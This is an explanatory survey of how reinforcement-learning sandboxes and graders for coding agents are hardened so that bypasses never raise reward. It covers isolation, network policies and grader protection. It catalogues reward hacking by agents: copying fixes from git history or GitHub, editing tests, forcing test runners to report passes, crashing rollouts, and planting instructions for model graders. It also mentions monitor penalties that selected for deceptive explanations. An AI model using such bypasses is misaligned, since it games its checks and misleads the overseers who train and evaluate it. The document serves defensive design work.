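# Hardening reinforcement-learning sandboxes so that bypassing constraints never raises reward

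## What would it mean for bypassing a constraint never to pay?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by having it attempt a task many times. An automatic check gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the program more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. AI companies use this method to turn language models into agents, which run commands, edit files and click through websites over many steps. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that separates its commands from the computers around it. Both the isolation and the scoring may have gaps. If an agent scores higher by getting around a limit, training makes it more likely to do so again. Hardening means changing sandboxes and scoring so that getting around a limit no longer raises the reward.

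An agent might be asked to fix a bug in an open-source library. It receives a copy of the repository (the library's code and its recorded history) from before the maintainers fixed the bug, a written description of the bug, and a shell for typing commands. When the agent reports that it has finished, a program runs tests that the agent has not seen. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is a rollout. The program that turns a rollout into a reward is the grader, which many papers call the verifier. The task, sandbox and grader together make up the environment. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI. They give a bug fix of this kind as their first example and warn that the field has not settled on a vocabulary.

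*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training coding agents, formalizes the arrangement. The agent follows a policy π, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. A rollout leaves the repository in some final state, and the grader maps that state to 0 or 1. Training pushes up J, the expected reward over all tasks and rollouts, which has no term for how the agent reached the final state.

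So the agent can score a 1 without repairing the code. It might find the maintainers' own fix in the repository's leftover history, download the corrected release, or change the tests. Each of these is a bypass, an action that gets round a limit on the agent's access or on how its work is graded. Before installing defences, Du and colleagues measured an incidence of 4.6 to 20.5 percent for reading the repository's history, 2.4 to 19.4 percent for editing test files and 1.9 percent for downloading the reference fix.

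Reward hacking is the wider term and means earning high reward without doing the intended task. A patch that recognises the test inputs and returns canned answers is reward hacking, even if the agent never left its working directory or touched a test. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates "reward gaming", which exploits a badly specified reward, from "reward tampering", which interferes with the process that computes it. Returning canned answers would be gaming, and editing the tests would be tampering. A copied fix fits neither label well, since the tests are intact and the code is right. Whether it counts as a hack depends on what the designers wanted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, define a hack as a wrong answer that the grader accepts, so the copied fix would not count unless "wrong" also covers how the agent got it. Gui (2026),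 in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts obtaining the answer instead of deriving it as cheating, but treats two similar cases as honest: browsing the full history with a routine command, and reproducing a fix that the model remembers from its training data. Someone has to decide how to classify such cases before anyone can ask whether bypassing a constraint raises reward.

This problem is older than language-model agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat in a racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over. It scored an average of 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the course.

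### The payoff condition

Hardening aims to ensure that, at every point in a task, the expected reward after bypassing a constraint is no higher than the expected reward without a bypass. This must hold for the current policy and for every policy that training may later produce.

In symbols, let h stand for everything that has happened in the rollout so far, and let b be a bypass open to the agent at that moment. Write Q(h, b, π) for the expected final reward if the agent does b and then carries on under policy π, and H(h, π) for the expected final reward if it carries on from h under π with no bypass at all. The condition is

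Q(h, b, π) ≤ H(h, π), for every h, every b and every π that training can reach.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier theoretical paper, describes how an agent that maximises reward may have an incentive to alter the program that computes it. If bypassing a constraint never raises reward, the agent has no such incentive, and it also has none to get around limits on access.

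The comparison has to start from the same h because agents don't try bypasses at random. Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task, in a sandbox with no network and no answer left in the history. The models usually tried to solve the task honestly first, then looked for the answer when they got stuck. They rarely looked on the easier problems. Rollouts that contain a bypass therefore come disproportionately from tasks the agent was about to fail, so their average reward could be well below that of other rollouts even if every bypass had helped.

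The expected reward after a bypass also includes any reward the bypass makes possible later. Listing a directory outside the repository earns nothing by itself, but it raises the expected reward if it shows where a copy of the tests is stored. Even a failed attempt can raise the expected reward if the error message contains information that helps the next attempt.

Then there are the later policies. An agent that botches a bypass 99 times in 100 today may, some thousands of rollouts on, have become good at it. Moya and colleagues work out how this looks from the outside. Let p be the share of answers that the grader accepts and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers then make up p(1 − q) of the total, while training sees and raises only p. They prove, for an idealised continuous form of training with a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer, that reward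 rises while correctness falls at some stage of training exactly when, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Suppose acceptance rises from 40 to 50 percent while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 40 percent. Reward goes up, but correct answers fall from 36 to 30 percent of all answers. Both sides of the inequality depend on the current policy, so it can be false early in a run and true later. Finding that bypassing did not raise reward in the first week is therefore weak evidence about the fourth. Moya and colleagues also prove that the complete training record would look statistically the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong, so detecting wrong answers requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of accepted answers.

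The requirement that a bypass never pay is strictest on tasks that the agent cannot solve, because H is 0 there and Q must be 0 as well. Any credit for a bypass on such a task, however small or unlikely, raises the expected reward. Suppose a bypass works one time in twenty and uses up the rollout. Trying it would greatly lower the expected reward on a bug that the agent fixes honestly 60 percent of the time, but would more than double it on a bug that the agent fixes honestly 2 percent of the time.

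Designers can't avoid the problem by dropping hard tasks, because agents need those tasks to learn. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum success rate of only about 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested including some tasks with a success rate of zero, which may become learnable as the agent improves. Such a task may also be broken, with no honest solution. Environment builders thus deliberately assemble collections of tasks in which honest work often earns almost no reward. One interviewee's standard was that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". That is about as strict as the payoff condition, and it is evidently hard to meet. Interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that checking for it took "many many iterations".

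### Blocked, unpaid, penalised

A designer can treat a bypass in three ways.

| Treatment | What becomes of the bypass | In the bug-fix task |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | It cannot succeed | The agent tries to download the corrected release; the sandbox has no route to the internet and the command fails |
| Unpaid | It can succeed but earns nothing extra | The agent rewrites a test file; the grader puts the original back before running the tests |
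| Penalised | It lowers the score | The agent rewrites a test file; a monitor notices, and the rollout scores −1, below the 0 for an honest failure |

Recent training reports rely on blocking bypasses and on ensuring that they do not raise reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes isolating each container from the network so that agents cannot fetch published fixes. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes isolating and restoring protected test files so that an agent's changes to them do not affect the final score. Du and colleagues do both. They run a firewall in a separate component that the agent cannot reach, and they add the tests only at grading time.

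Restoring the tests has a large practical advantage, which is that nobody has to detect anything. The grader performs the same steps whether or not the agent edited a file. Penalties depend on detection, and a little arithmetic brings out the difference. Say a monitor catches a bypass with probability d and gives the rollout a score of −c, while an uncaught bypass earns the full reward of 1 with probability s. The expected reward after the bypass is

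(1 − d)s − dc.

On an unsolvable task, this must not exceed 0. If a caught rollout scores 0, then c is 0, and the monitor must catch every attempt (d = 1) at any bypass that ever works. If a caught rollout scores −1 and the bypass always works when it isn't caught, catching half of the attempts is enough. Penalties therefore look attractive, because a mediocre monitor suffices.

However, d depends on the policy. If an agent learns to disguise its bypasses, d falls, and a condition that held for the earlier policy can fail for the later one. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), a controlled comparison using 20 training runs of a small model on Python repositories, found a similar problem. Penalties based on a monitor's reading of the agent's output either selected for deceptive explanations or, when the monitor raised a false alarm, punished valid solutions. The study covers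 one small model on short tasks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Still, it is evidence against relying on a penalty instead of removing the path by which the bypass raises reward.

Blocking bypasses and withholding reward for them protect only against strategies the designers thought of. Du and colleagues say their defences address the failures seen in their experiments but do not guarantee robustness against other strategies.

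### Why better scoring alone cannot do it

A theorem bears on whether a designer could write a test suite so good that the limits stopped mattering. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking and asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one really wants. In the bug-fix task, the true reward is for a repaired library and the proxy is for passing tests.

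Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable over a set of policies if raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. A single pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order makes them hackable. For example, suppose one agent repairs 30 percent of bugs and passes the tests on exactly those, while another repairs 10 percent but passes on 50 percent by editing tests. The second agent earns a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

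Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot. Its owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen clean and values each room at 1. The robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, so there are eight possible policies. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable despite omitting the kitchen, because it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

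The proxy looks harmless only because cleaning just the kitchen and cleaning just the attic are worth the same to the owner, so ranking the attic higher does no damage. If the robot can act probabilistically, however, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that cleans the attic nine times in ten is worth 0.9 to the owner and scores 0.9 on the proxy, while a policy that always cleans the kitchen is worth 1 and scores 0.

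This happens in general because expected reward is linear in a policy's visit counts, the expected number of times (discounted for delay) that the policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward is the sum of those counts, each weighted by the reward for that action in that state. The true reward and the proxy therefore each have a direction of steepest increase in the space of visit counts, and if the directions differ, some small step raises one and lowers the other. When the set of policies includes all small steps around some point (that is, it contains an open set), that step leads to another available policy, and the two policies form a reversal. The only pairs of rewards without a reversal are those in which one reward is trivial, meaning constant across all the policies, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank every policy in the same order. The paper's abstract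 mentions only the trivial case, although the theorem allows both.

The set of all stochastic policies, which assign probabilities to actions, contains an open set. So do the set of policies whose score is within any fixed margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so considering only well-trained agents doesn't help.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and gives no reason to think that a particular test suite is one. It also requires a finite set of policies, and a neural network's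 policies do not form one because the network can shift its probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts. Some infinite policy sets that contain no open set allow such a proxy, and others do not.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reversal even if training would never encounter the policies involved, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call it too restrictive and propose a definition based on a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy drives the true reward below the base policy's level. This fits the bug-fix task fairly well. Among patches written in good faith, passing the tests correlates with fixing the bug, but the correlation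 breaks once an agent learns to reach the tests. They propose penalising the agent for straying far from the situations and actions of the base policy, which limits how far training can optimise the proxy.

The theorem holds regardless of how actions lead to results, so it still applies when a stricter sandbox changes how they do. It does not rule out the payoff condition, however, and a sandbox can remove outcomes where the test result does not match the designer's intention. If every final state the agent can reach either passes the tests with the bug repaired or fails them with the bug still there, the two rewards are equivalent, which is the exception the theorem allows. Blocking the download and restoring the tests both bring the environment closer to this condition, the first by changing what the agent can do and the second by changing how the grader scores it. Skalse and colleagues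 conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation, unless one gives up optimising rewards altogether.

The payoff condition is also weaker than unhackability. It covers only bypasses, so it can hold even when an environment's tests are too limited to catch a patch that fails on untested inputs. Such a patch doesn't bypass any constraint, so no amount of isolation will prevent it.

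## How is the agent kept away from everything it does not need?

To copy the maintainers' fix, edit the tests or download the corrected release, an agent needs access that it doesn't need for an honest repair. A designer who withholds that access prevents these shortcuts without having to predict how an agent would use it.

Security engineers call this rule least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer privileged programs that can interact in unintended ways. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if someone later suspects misuse of a privilege.

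"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" observes that flaws that open an unwanted access path go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, may try such paths in thousands of rollouts. Withholding access removes a bypass b from the set that the payoff condition has to cover. For each kind of access that remains, the designer has to ask whether it could ever raise the reward.

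The agent in the bug-fix task needs to read and edit the repository, run a compiler and perhaps install some libraries. It does not need later versions of the code, the hidden tests, files from other rollouts, the open web or keys to the company's services.

### What containers, gVisor and microVMs isolate

Programs reach files, other processes and the network by making requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A bug in how the kernel handles a system call can give a program control of the whole machine, so it matters which kernel the agent's programs can call.

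A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host machine. The host's kernel gives them their own view of files, processes and network, and can filter their system calls. But every container on the machine shares that kernel, so the agent's code is, as gVisor's developers put it, "only one system call away from host compromise". Filters help most when an operator knows exactly which calls a program needs. A coding agent may compile and run almost anything, so its filter has to allow a wide range of calls.

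A virtual machine adds a second kernel. The agent's programs call this guest kernel, and a hypervisor handles the limited set of events that pass between guest and host. The isolation is strong, but each machine reserves resources in advance and boots a full operating system. MicroVMs are lightweight virtual machines that reduce this overhead. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presents a microVM that Amazon Web Services designed for serverless computing, where customers supply small functions and the provider runs them.

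gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. It reimplements the Linux system calls and answers them itself. If a sandboxed program asks for its process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and makes no call to the host. Some requests do require the host's help, and for those gVisor makes its own calls from a restricted list, never passing the program's call through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host kernel, which share no code. The cost is compatibility, since a program cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor lacks. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places containers, gVisor and Firecracker on one spectrum, according to how much work moves out of the host kernel and into an isolated guest.

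A microVM is not obviously safer than gVisor. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that safety depends on how much host code each one exposes, and that the use of virtualisation hardware is little evidence of safety by itself. The gVisor project has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument seems sound. Neither approach stops side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from traces that other programs leave in a shared processor.

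Large training platforms combine these layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once and offers Firecracker microVMs for security-sensitive work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that demand had grown to millions of sandboxes. The platform places containers inside virtual machines and gives each sandbox its own network policy and its own AppArmor profile, a list of permitted operations that the kernel enforces. An agent that broke out of its container would still be inside a virtual machine, not on the host.

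All this protects the host, but an agent can still read a leftover fix in the repository's history without leaving the sandbox. gVisor's developers acknowledge that an attacker inside the sandbox keeps whatever access the operator gave it. The contents of the sandbox therefore matter at least as much as its isolation for the payoff condition.

### Users, files, processes and credentials

On Linux, an ordinary user can change only certain files, while the administrator, called root, can normally change anything. The kernel divides root's powers into capabilities, such as setting the clock or overriding file permissions, which an operator can grant individually. The strictest choice is to run the agent as an ordinary user with no capabilities. Root access is less dangerous under gVisor, where even root can alter only the sandbox's virtual resources, not the host's.

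For files, the hard part is knowing what the sandbox contains. Gui explains that deleting a branch in Git, the tool that stores a repository's history, removes only a pointer. The commits behind it remain in storage until a clean-up removes them, by default after a grace period, so a designer who deletes the branch containing the fix may leave the fix in the sandbox. Sometimes the fix is still on an existing branch. Zarov and colleagues inspected the coding tasks that Xiaomi released with MiMo-V2.6 and found the finished implementation on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks.

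Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults also applies here. It says that a system should deny access unless someone has granted it. If a designer forgets to grant access, a legitimate program fails and somebody soon notices, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed. Cleaning a repository relies on prohibitions, because the designer has to think of everything that might contain the answer. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), on an open-weight coding model, describes cleaning the history for most bug-fix tasks but using a safer method for ProgramBench, a set of tasks in which the agent rebuilds a program from its behaviour. There the sandbox starts as a fresh container and the developers add only the compiled program and its documentation, so the original repository is never in it.

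The agent also needs to be separated from other processes. If two rollouts shared a sandbox, one could leave an answer where the other would find it, so training systems commonly give each session its own sandbox and discard it afterwards. However, some platform software has to run alongside the agent, such as the program that receives its commands and returns the output. An agent with enough control over other processes could interfere with that software.

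Credentials are passwords and keys that open other systems. Leaving them out of the sandbox is simpler than hiding them, and it means the sandbox has none to leak. Gui points out that the searches his models ran would have reached the home directory, other repositories and credentials on a developer's own computer. In his sandbox, the same commands reached only a bare container image.

### Root inside, nothing inside trusted

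*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a sandbox's threat model, meaning what its designers assume an attacker can do. Researchers at the company General Reasoning trained a language model in 147 environments to act as a team of up to nine agents, with a chief executive that hires specialists. Each team shares one sandbox, and the designers assume that the model will use any capability the environment exposes.

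The team's shell runs as root inside gVisor with four capabilities, which let it change who owns a file, override file permissions, and set user and group identifiers. It cannot trace other processes, change its root directory, send signals to other users' processes or set the clock. It can still rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, including the compiler, the system libraries, the grading inputs and the platform's command runner.

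Zarov and colleagues trust nothing inside the sandbox. Their trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the reward to be sound, consists of the gVisor kernel, the environment server (a separate program that hands out tasks and returns results) and platform services such as the network proxy. Four rules follow.

- Reference answers stay on the environment server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when grading begins.
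- If a task requires the agent to write a program from scratch, the environment checks the source code and the build before running the result.
- The environment server judges whether anyone has tampered with the compiler or the grading inputs, by comparing a current listing of those files with one from setup.
- Network rules operate outside the sandbox, where nothing inside can change them.

The tampering check depends on the agent lacking the capability to set the system clock. Linux records when a file's contents were last modified and, separately, when anything about the file last changed. An agent can reset the first time but would have to set the clock to fake the second, so the server can still detect a replaced file. The server repeats the comparison after grading and before giving credit, and it never reuses a stored result. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same caution in their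 principle of complete mediation, which calls for checking every access and being wary of designs that save time by remembering earlier results.

The comparison happens outside the sandbox, but the listing comes from tools inside it, and Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with root could replace those tools. The listing covers the directories that contain the tools, so a crude replacement would show up, but a coordinated replacement of several tools would not. Zarov and colleagues have not seen an agent do this. The platform also keeps a log of every tool call outside the sandbox, and searching it for writes to system directories would reveal such a replacement.

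They considered four other designs and rejected them. The first only isolated the finished program while it ran, using a jail (a smaller sandbox within the sandbox), a less privileged user or a separate grading machine. That limits what the program can do but not what it contains, so an agent could still build a table of answers or a whole language interpreter into it. The second moved building and grading to the environment server. Tampering in the sandbox would no longer matter, but the agent's code would then run next to the reference answers, with network access, on a machine that every session shares.

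The third design was to verify the checking tools, for example by computing a digital fingerprint of each. This is circular, because tools in the same sandbox compute the fingerprints. Uploading a clean checker doesn't help either, since the agent controls the shell that runs it and can restore the original files until the check finishes.

The fourth was a mandatory jail, meaning the grader would refuse to grade any program it could not confine. An accident on a task that asked for a database server written in Rust shows why this is attractive. An agent submitted a Rust program that merely launched a server written in Python. A jail should have prevented this, but the tool that builds the jail fails when root runs it under these restrictions. The grader had silently continued without a jail, running submissions as root with access to every file. Zarov and colleagues still let grading continue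 when the jail fails, and record the failure in the result's metadata. Stopping would follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, but an agent could then break the jail on purpose and turn every grade into an error, which aborts the session without a score.

Refusing to grade a rollout can benefit the agent during training, because a rollout heading for a low score then disappears from the data or gets another try. Refusal is therefore not always the safe outcome, as it normally is in computer security. DeepSeek's platform removes the benefit by counting a rollout as failed if the agent crashes its environment. However, a zero caused by faulty infrastructure trains the model as though its work had been bad. *IQuest-Q1* describes sorting failures by cause, so that errors the agent caused count against it and unrelated faults are excluded from training. This works only if the agent can't make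 a deliberate crash look like an unrelated fault.

Gui's sandbox is nearly the opposite of Avalon-M1's. The agent runs as an unprivileged user in a disposable container with no network and a read-only environment. It can't replace system tools, so a check that runs inside the container is more credible than it would be if the agent had root. But the agent can't edit the code either. Gui wanted to observe what models try, and letting them read and run searches is enough for that. An environment that scores working software has to let the agent write and build it.

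Avalon-M1 gives its agents root inside a virtual machine-like space that the designers already treat as untrusted. The agents have no power over the trusted base, so this need not breach least privilege. It presumably also spares the builders from working out which system files a legitimate build must change in each of 147 environments. A more restrictive option is to run the agent as an unprivileged user who can write only to the repository. Zarov and colleagues do something similar with OCaml programs, which they run as an unprivileged user in a jail that does not need root.

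### The network as a policy

Rebuilding each repository to contain nothing later than the task did not stop agents from copying fixes. Zarov and colleagues found that in 24 of 66 sessions on OpenSWE, a collection of coding tasks, the agent then downloaded the repository or the published fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. The comparison was not controlled. If these agents, like Gui's, turned to copying when they were stuck, the download helped more than the difference in reward suggests.

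The simplest protection is to cut off network access, and Zarov and colleagues did so where they could. But some tasks need the network, because setup copies repositories and installs libraries, and a machine-learning task may require the agent to download a trained model. They therefore gave each sandbox its own network policy, which a proxy outside the sandbox enforces.

A policy is an ordered list of rules that allow or deny a request by its host (the site), path (the page or file on that site) and method (for instance, whether it fetches or sends data). Ready-made sets of permissions for common package registries follow these rules, and a final rule denies everything else. The proxy inspects each request inside the encrypted connection, because from outside it could read only the host and could not allow one file on a site while denying another. A denied request fails at once and returns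 the reason, so the agent's tools don't hang. In trial mode, a policy logs the requests it would deny but doesn't block them.

Setup often needs wider access than the agent should have, so the environment installs what the task requires under one policy and switches to a narrower one before the agent's first command. The switch is complete only when the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old one, including those still waiting for a reply. Otherwise, the agent might inherit an open connection to a site that the new policy blocks. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this problem, in which a system keeps using a permission after someone has withdrawn it.

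The hardest case is the package registry, a public store of software libraries from which a build downloads its dependencies. If the agent's task is to repair a library, the same registry may contain the repaired version, and a rule that covers the whole host cannot block that version without also blocking the dependencies. For tasks in the programming language Go, the public registry can serve later versions of the repository the agent is meant to fix, either directly or through copies under other owners' names. Zarov and colleagues place rules that deny the repository and its copies ahead of the rule that allows the registry. For machine-learning tasks, they allow packages and model downloads but deny the datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

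These exceptions work as a blocklist, so a copy nobody listed gets through. Supplying the dependencies in advance avoids this problem. For tasks meant to run offline, *IQuest-Q1* describes replacing external dependencies with local stand-ins, which leaves the agent no registry to query. This takes more work for each task and restricts what the agent can practise.

Some of IQuest-Q1's environments intercept the agent's tool calls before they run and block those that match rules the developers based on hacks they had already observed. Such a filter is easy to add to an existing coding tool, but it has to detect a forbidden request from the command, whereas a proxy inspects the request itself. In both systems, a refused agent learns that it has hit a limit, which lets it return to legitimate work but may also help its next bypass attempt.

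Network rules cannot remove what a model already remembers from training. Zarov and colleagues describe an environment for betting on past cricket matches in which agents won 61.8 percent of their bets, compared with the 57.5 percent implied by a well-calibrated market. They suspect that the model saw the results in its original training data. In a simulator for catastrophe insurance, they altered the historical storms so that an agent could not recognise the season and recall what happened.

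### Which outside services belong to the trusted base?

A service outside the sandbox belongs to the trusted base if the agent can send it requests, directly or through another program, and a wrong or overly permissive response could raise the reward. The network proxy and the environment server both qualify. So does any permitted package registry, and the proxy's rules are there to compensate for the training operators' lack of control over it. Logs qualify wherever designers rely on them to detect tampering. DeepSeek's platform keeps an ordered record of every command and result for each sandbox, which is useful as evidence only if the agent cannot edit it.

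The server that runs the model is easier to overlook because it seems to be part of the agent rather than its surroundings. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* (August 2026) reported that an inference server had given supposedly offline sandboxes access to the web. Developers have since closed that gap with allow and deny lists that also cover the server. gVisor's developers point out that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if a vulnerable service is within reach. An agent can use a service to get access it doesn't have itself, so restricting the sandbox alone is not enough.

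Each additional trusted service adds code in which a single mistake can create a security hole. Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping protection mechanisms small and simple so that people could inspect them line by line. Detailed network rules make this harder because they require a proxy that reads encrypted traffic, a list of exceptions for each task and a reliable way to switch between policies. Turning the network off requires almost none of this, but many tasks need network access.

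## How are the tests and the grader protected?

Even if an agent has little access, the grader must still process its work. To score a bug fix, the grader must run the agent's code in a directory the agent could have rearranged. A grader is immutable if the agent cannot change its procedure. The agent determines the repository's final state, but it should not be able to affect how the grader turns that state into a reward.

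In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) list the safeguards they built for a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks. Zarov and colleagues describe the safeguards in Avalon-M1's training environments. Together, the two lists cover nearly every step from the agent's last command to the reward.

### From the last command to the reward

When the agent in the bug-fix task reports that it is finished, some of its programs may still be running, and a background process could change files during the tests. Heiner and colleagues therefore stop leftover processes before grading, again after the automated tests and once more after the grader finishes. Repeating this step makes sense because the tests run the agent's code, which can start new processes. In *Truthgate*, a study of cheating by coding agents, Ghosh (2026) takes the simpler approach of stopping the agent's whole container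 before copying the workspace out of it.

The grader needs a record of what the agent changed. Git can produce one, but it also follows repository settings that the agent controls. The agent could use ignore rules or hooks (programs that Git runs automatically) to hide an edit. Heiner and colleagues' tool disregards those settings and compares the files with the starting commit, so it captures changes whether or not the agent committed them.

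The platform should copy the hidden tests into the sandbox just before it runs them. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that an agent can generally read anything built into the sandbox image. Zarov and colleagues found several environments that had left the hidden tests where the agent could find them. Those environments now copy the tests into a randomly named directory at submission and delete them afterwards.

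Deleting the hidden tests after grading matters if the agent will go on working. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents handled a series of requests in one repository. In the first run, the grader ran its hidden tests inside the agent's container and saved the container with the tests still in it, so the agent could see them during later requests. These earlier tests never included the ones used to grade the current request, yet they raised success rates by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with clean data. In the second run, the researchers took a snapshot of the agent's files before any hidden material entered the container and graded a throwaway copy.

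Restoring the original test files doesn't restore everything the tests depend on. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts changes to tests, fixtures (the prepared inputs for a test) and stored expected outputs as tampering. If a grader restores only the test code, it may compare the agent's output with an expected output that the agent wrote. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, has a separate category for patches that weaken an existing test outside the hidden set. A grader that replaces only the hidden set would not undo those changes.

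The test runner is the program that finds the tests, executes them and reports the results. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent that scored 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug fixes, by making the runner report every test as passed. An agent can exploit the compiler and the system libraries in similar ways. In Avalon-M1's Rust environments, the environment server checks the compiler for tampering again before every build. The build then runs offline, with fresh directories and without the settings accumulated in the agent's shell.

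Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read the reward back from a file, which the agent could have planted in advance. Heiner and colleagues instead take the grade from the grader's output and flag any reward file that existed before grading. They also check that the grader program's hash, its digital fingerprint, matches that of the official release. If tools inside the agent's container compute that hash, the check is as circular as the one Zarov and colleagues rejected.

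Under fail-closed scoring, a rollout that produces no valid result earns nothing. Heiner and colleagues instead discard and re-run attempts that end in an error or reach the five-hour limit. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but in training it would bring back the incentive to crash. For example, an agent that fixes 30 percent of bugs might learn to crash half of its failing attempts. Of every 100 attempts, 30 would pass, 35 would fail and 35 would be discarded, so its measured success rate would rise to 46 percent (30 of 65) without any improvement in its work.

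Zarov and colleagues point out that the false zeros that fail-closed scoring can produce tend to correlate with the agent's behaviour, so they bias learning as well as adding noise. If the sandbox kills builds that use a lot of memory, for example, training will steer the agent away from large builds, including correct ones.

The two systems also differ in where they grade. Heiner and colleagues grade in the agent's own container, because their grader is a language-model agent that runs the finished software and sometimes opens it in a browser. They treat test output as evidence and never as the score, so the grader sees a doctored test suite alongside the list of the agent's changes. Ghosh runs his hidden checks on a copy of the workspace in fresh containers. This excludes any system tools the agent replaced, which makes it the stronger default for a task with ordinary tests. But the grader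 still has to run the code in the copied workspace.

### The confused deputy

Making the test files read-only is not enough to protect them, as an old incident in computer security illustrates. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the operators had let it write to its own system directory, which also contained the company's billing file.

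A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

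The grader can read the hidden tests and determine the reward, but it takes code, settings and file names from a workspace that the agent controls. Even if read-only permissions stop the agent from writing to the tests, the grader can still load a configuration file from the repository and apply the agent's settings with the grader's permissions.

Zarov and colleagues ran into several versions of this problem. In a decompilation task, where the agent reconstructs source code from a finished program, the build could use its own access to include the original source file if the submission named it, much as at Tymshare. In another task, agents had to write a C compiler from scratch, and one submission generated programs that called gcc, an existing compiler. The agent's compiler ran in a jail, but the grader linked and ran the programs it produced outside that jail. In a third task, the grader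 checked mathematical proofs but fingerprinted only the types of the definitions, so an agent could rewrite the definitions' contents and change what it had to prove.

The same applies to language-model graders, except that the misleading input is text. An agent can leave instructions for AI tools in the workspace, or print test output that looks like part of the grading prompt. Heiner and colleagues' grader ignores instruction files in the workspace, and tags mark the test output as material to assess. A tag is weaker than a file permission because it works only if the model treats it as a boundary.

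Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. (Linux capabilities are a different mechanism.) The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

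For the bug-fix task, this suggests splitting the grader into two processes. The first would run the agent's code, with access only to the test inputs and a channel for returning outputs. The second would hold the expected outputs, compare them with the returned ones and set the reward, without ever executing anything from the workspace. The agent's code could then return wrong answers but could not reach the comparison. Many unit tests would need rewriting, though, because they load the library directly and run in the same process as the code they test. That is presumably one reason designers rely so much on fresh containers and fingerprints.

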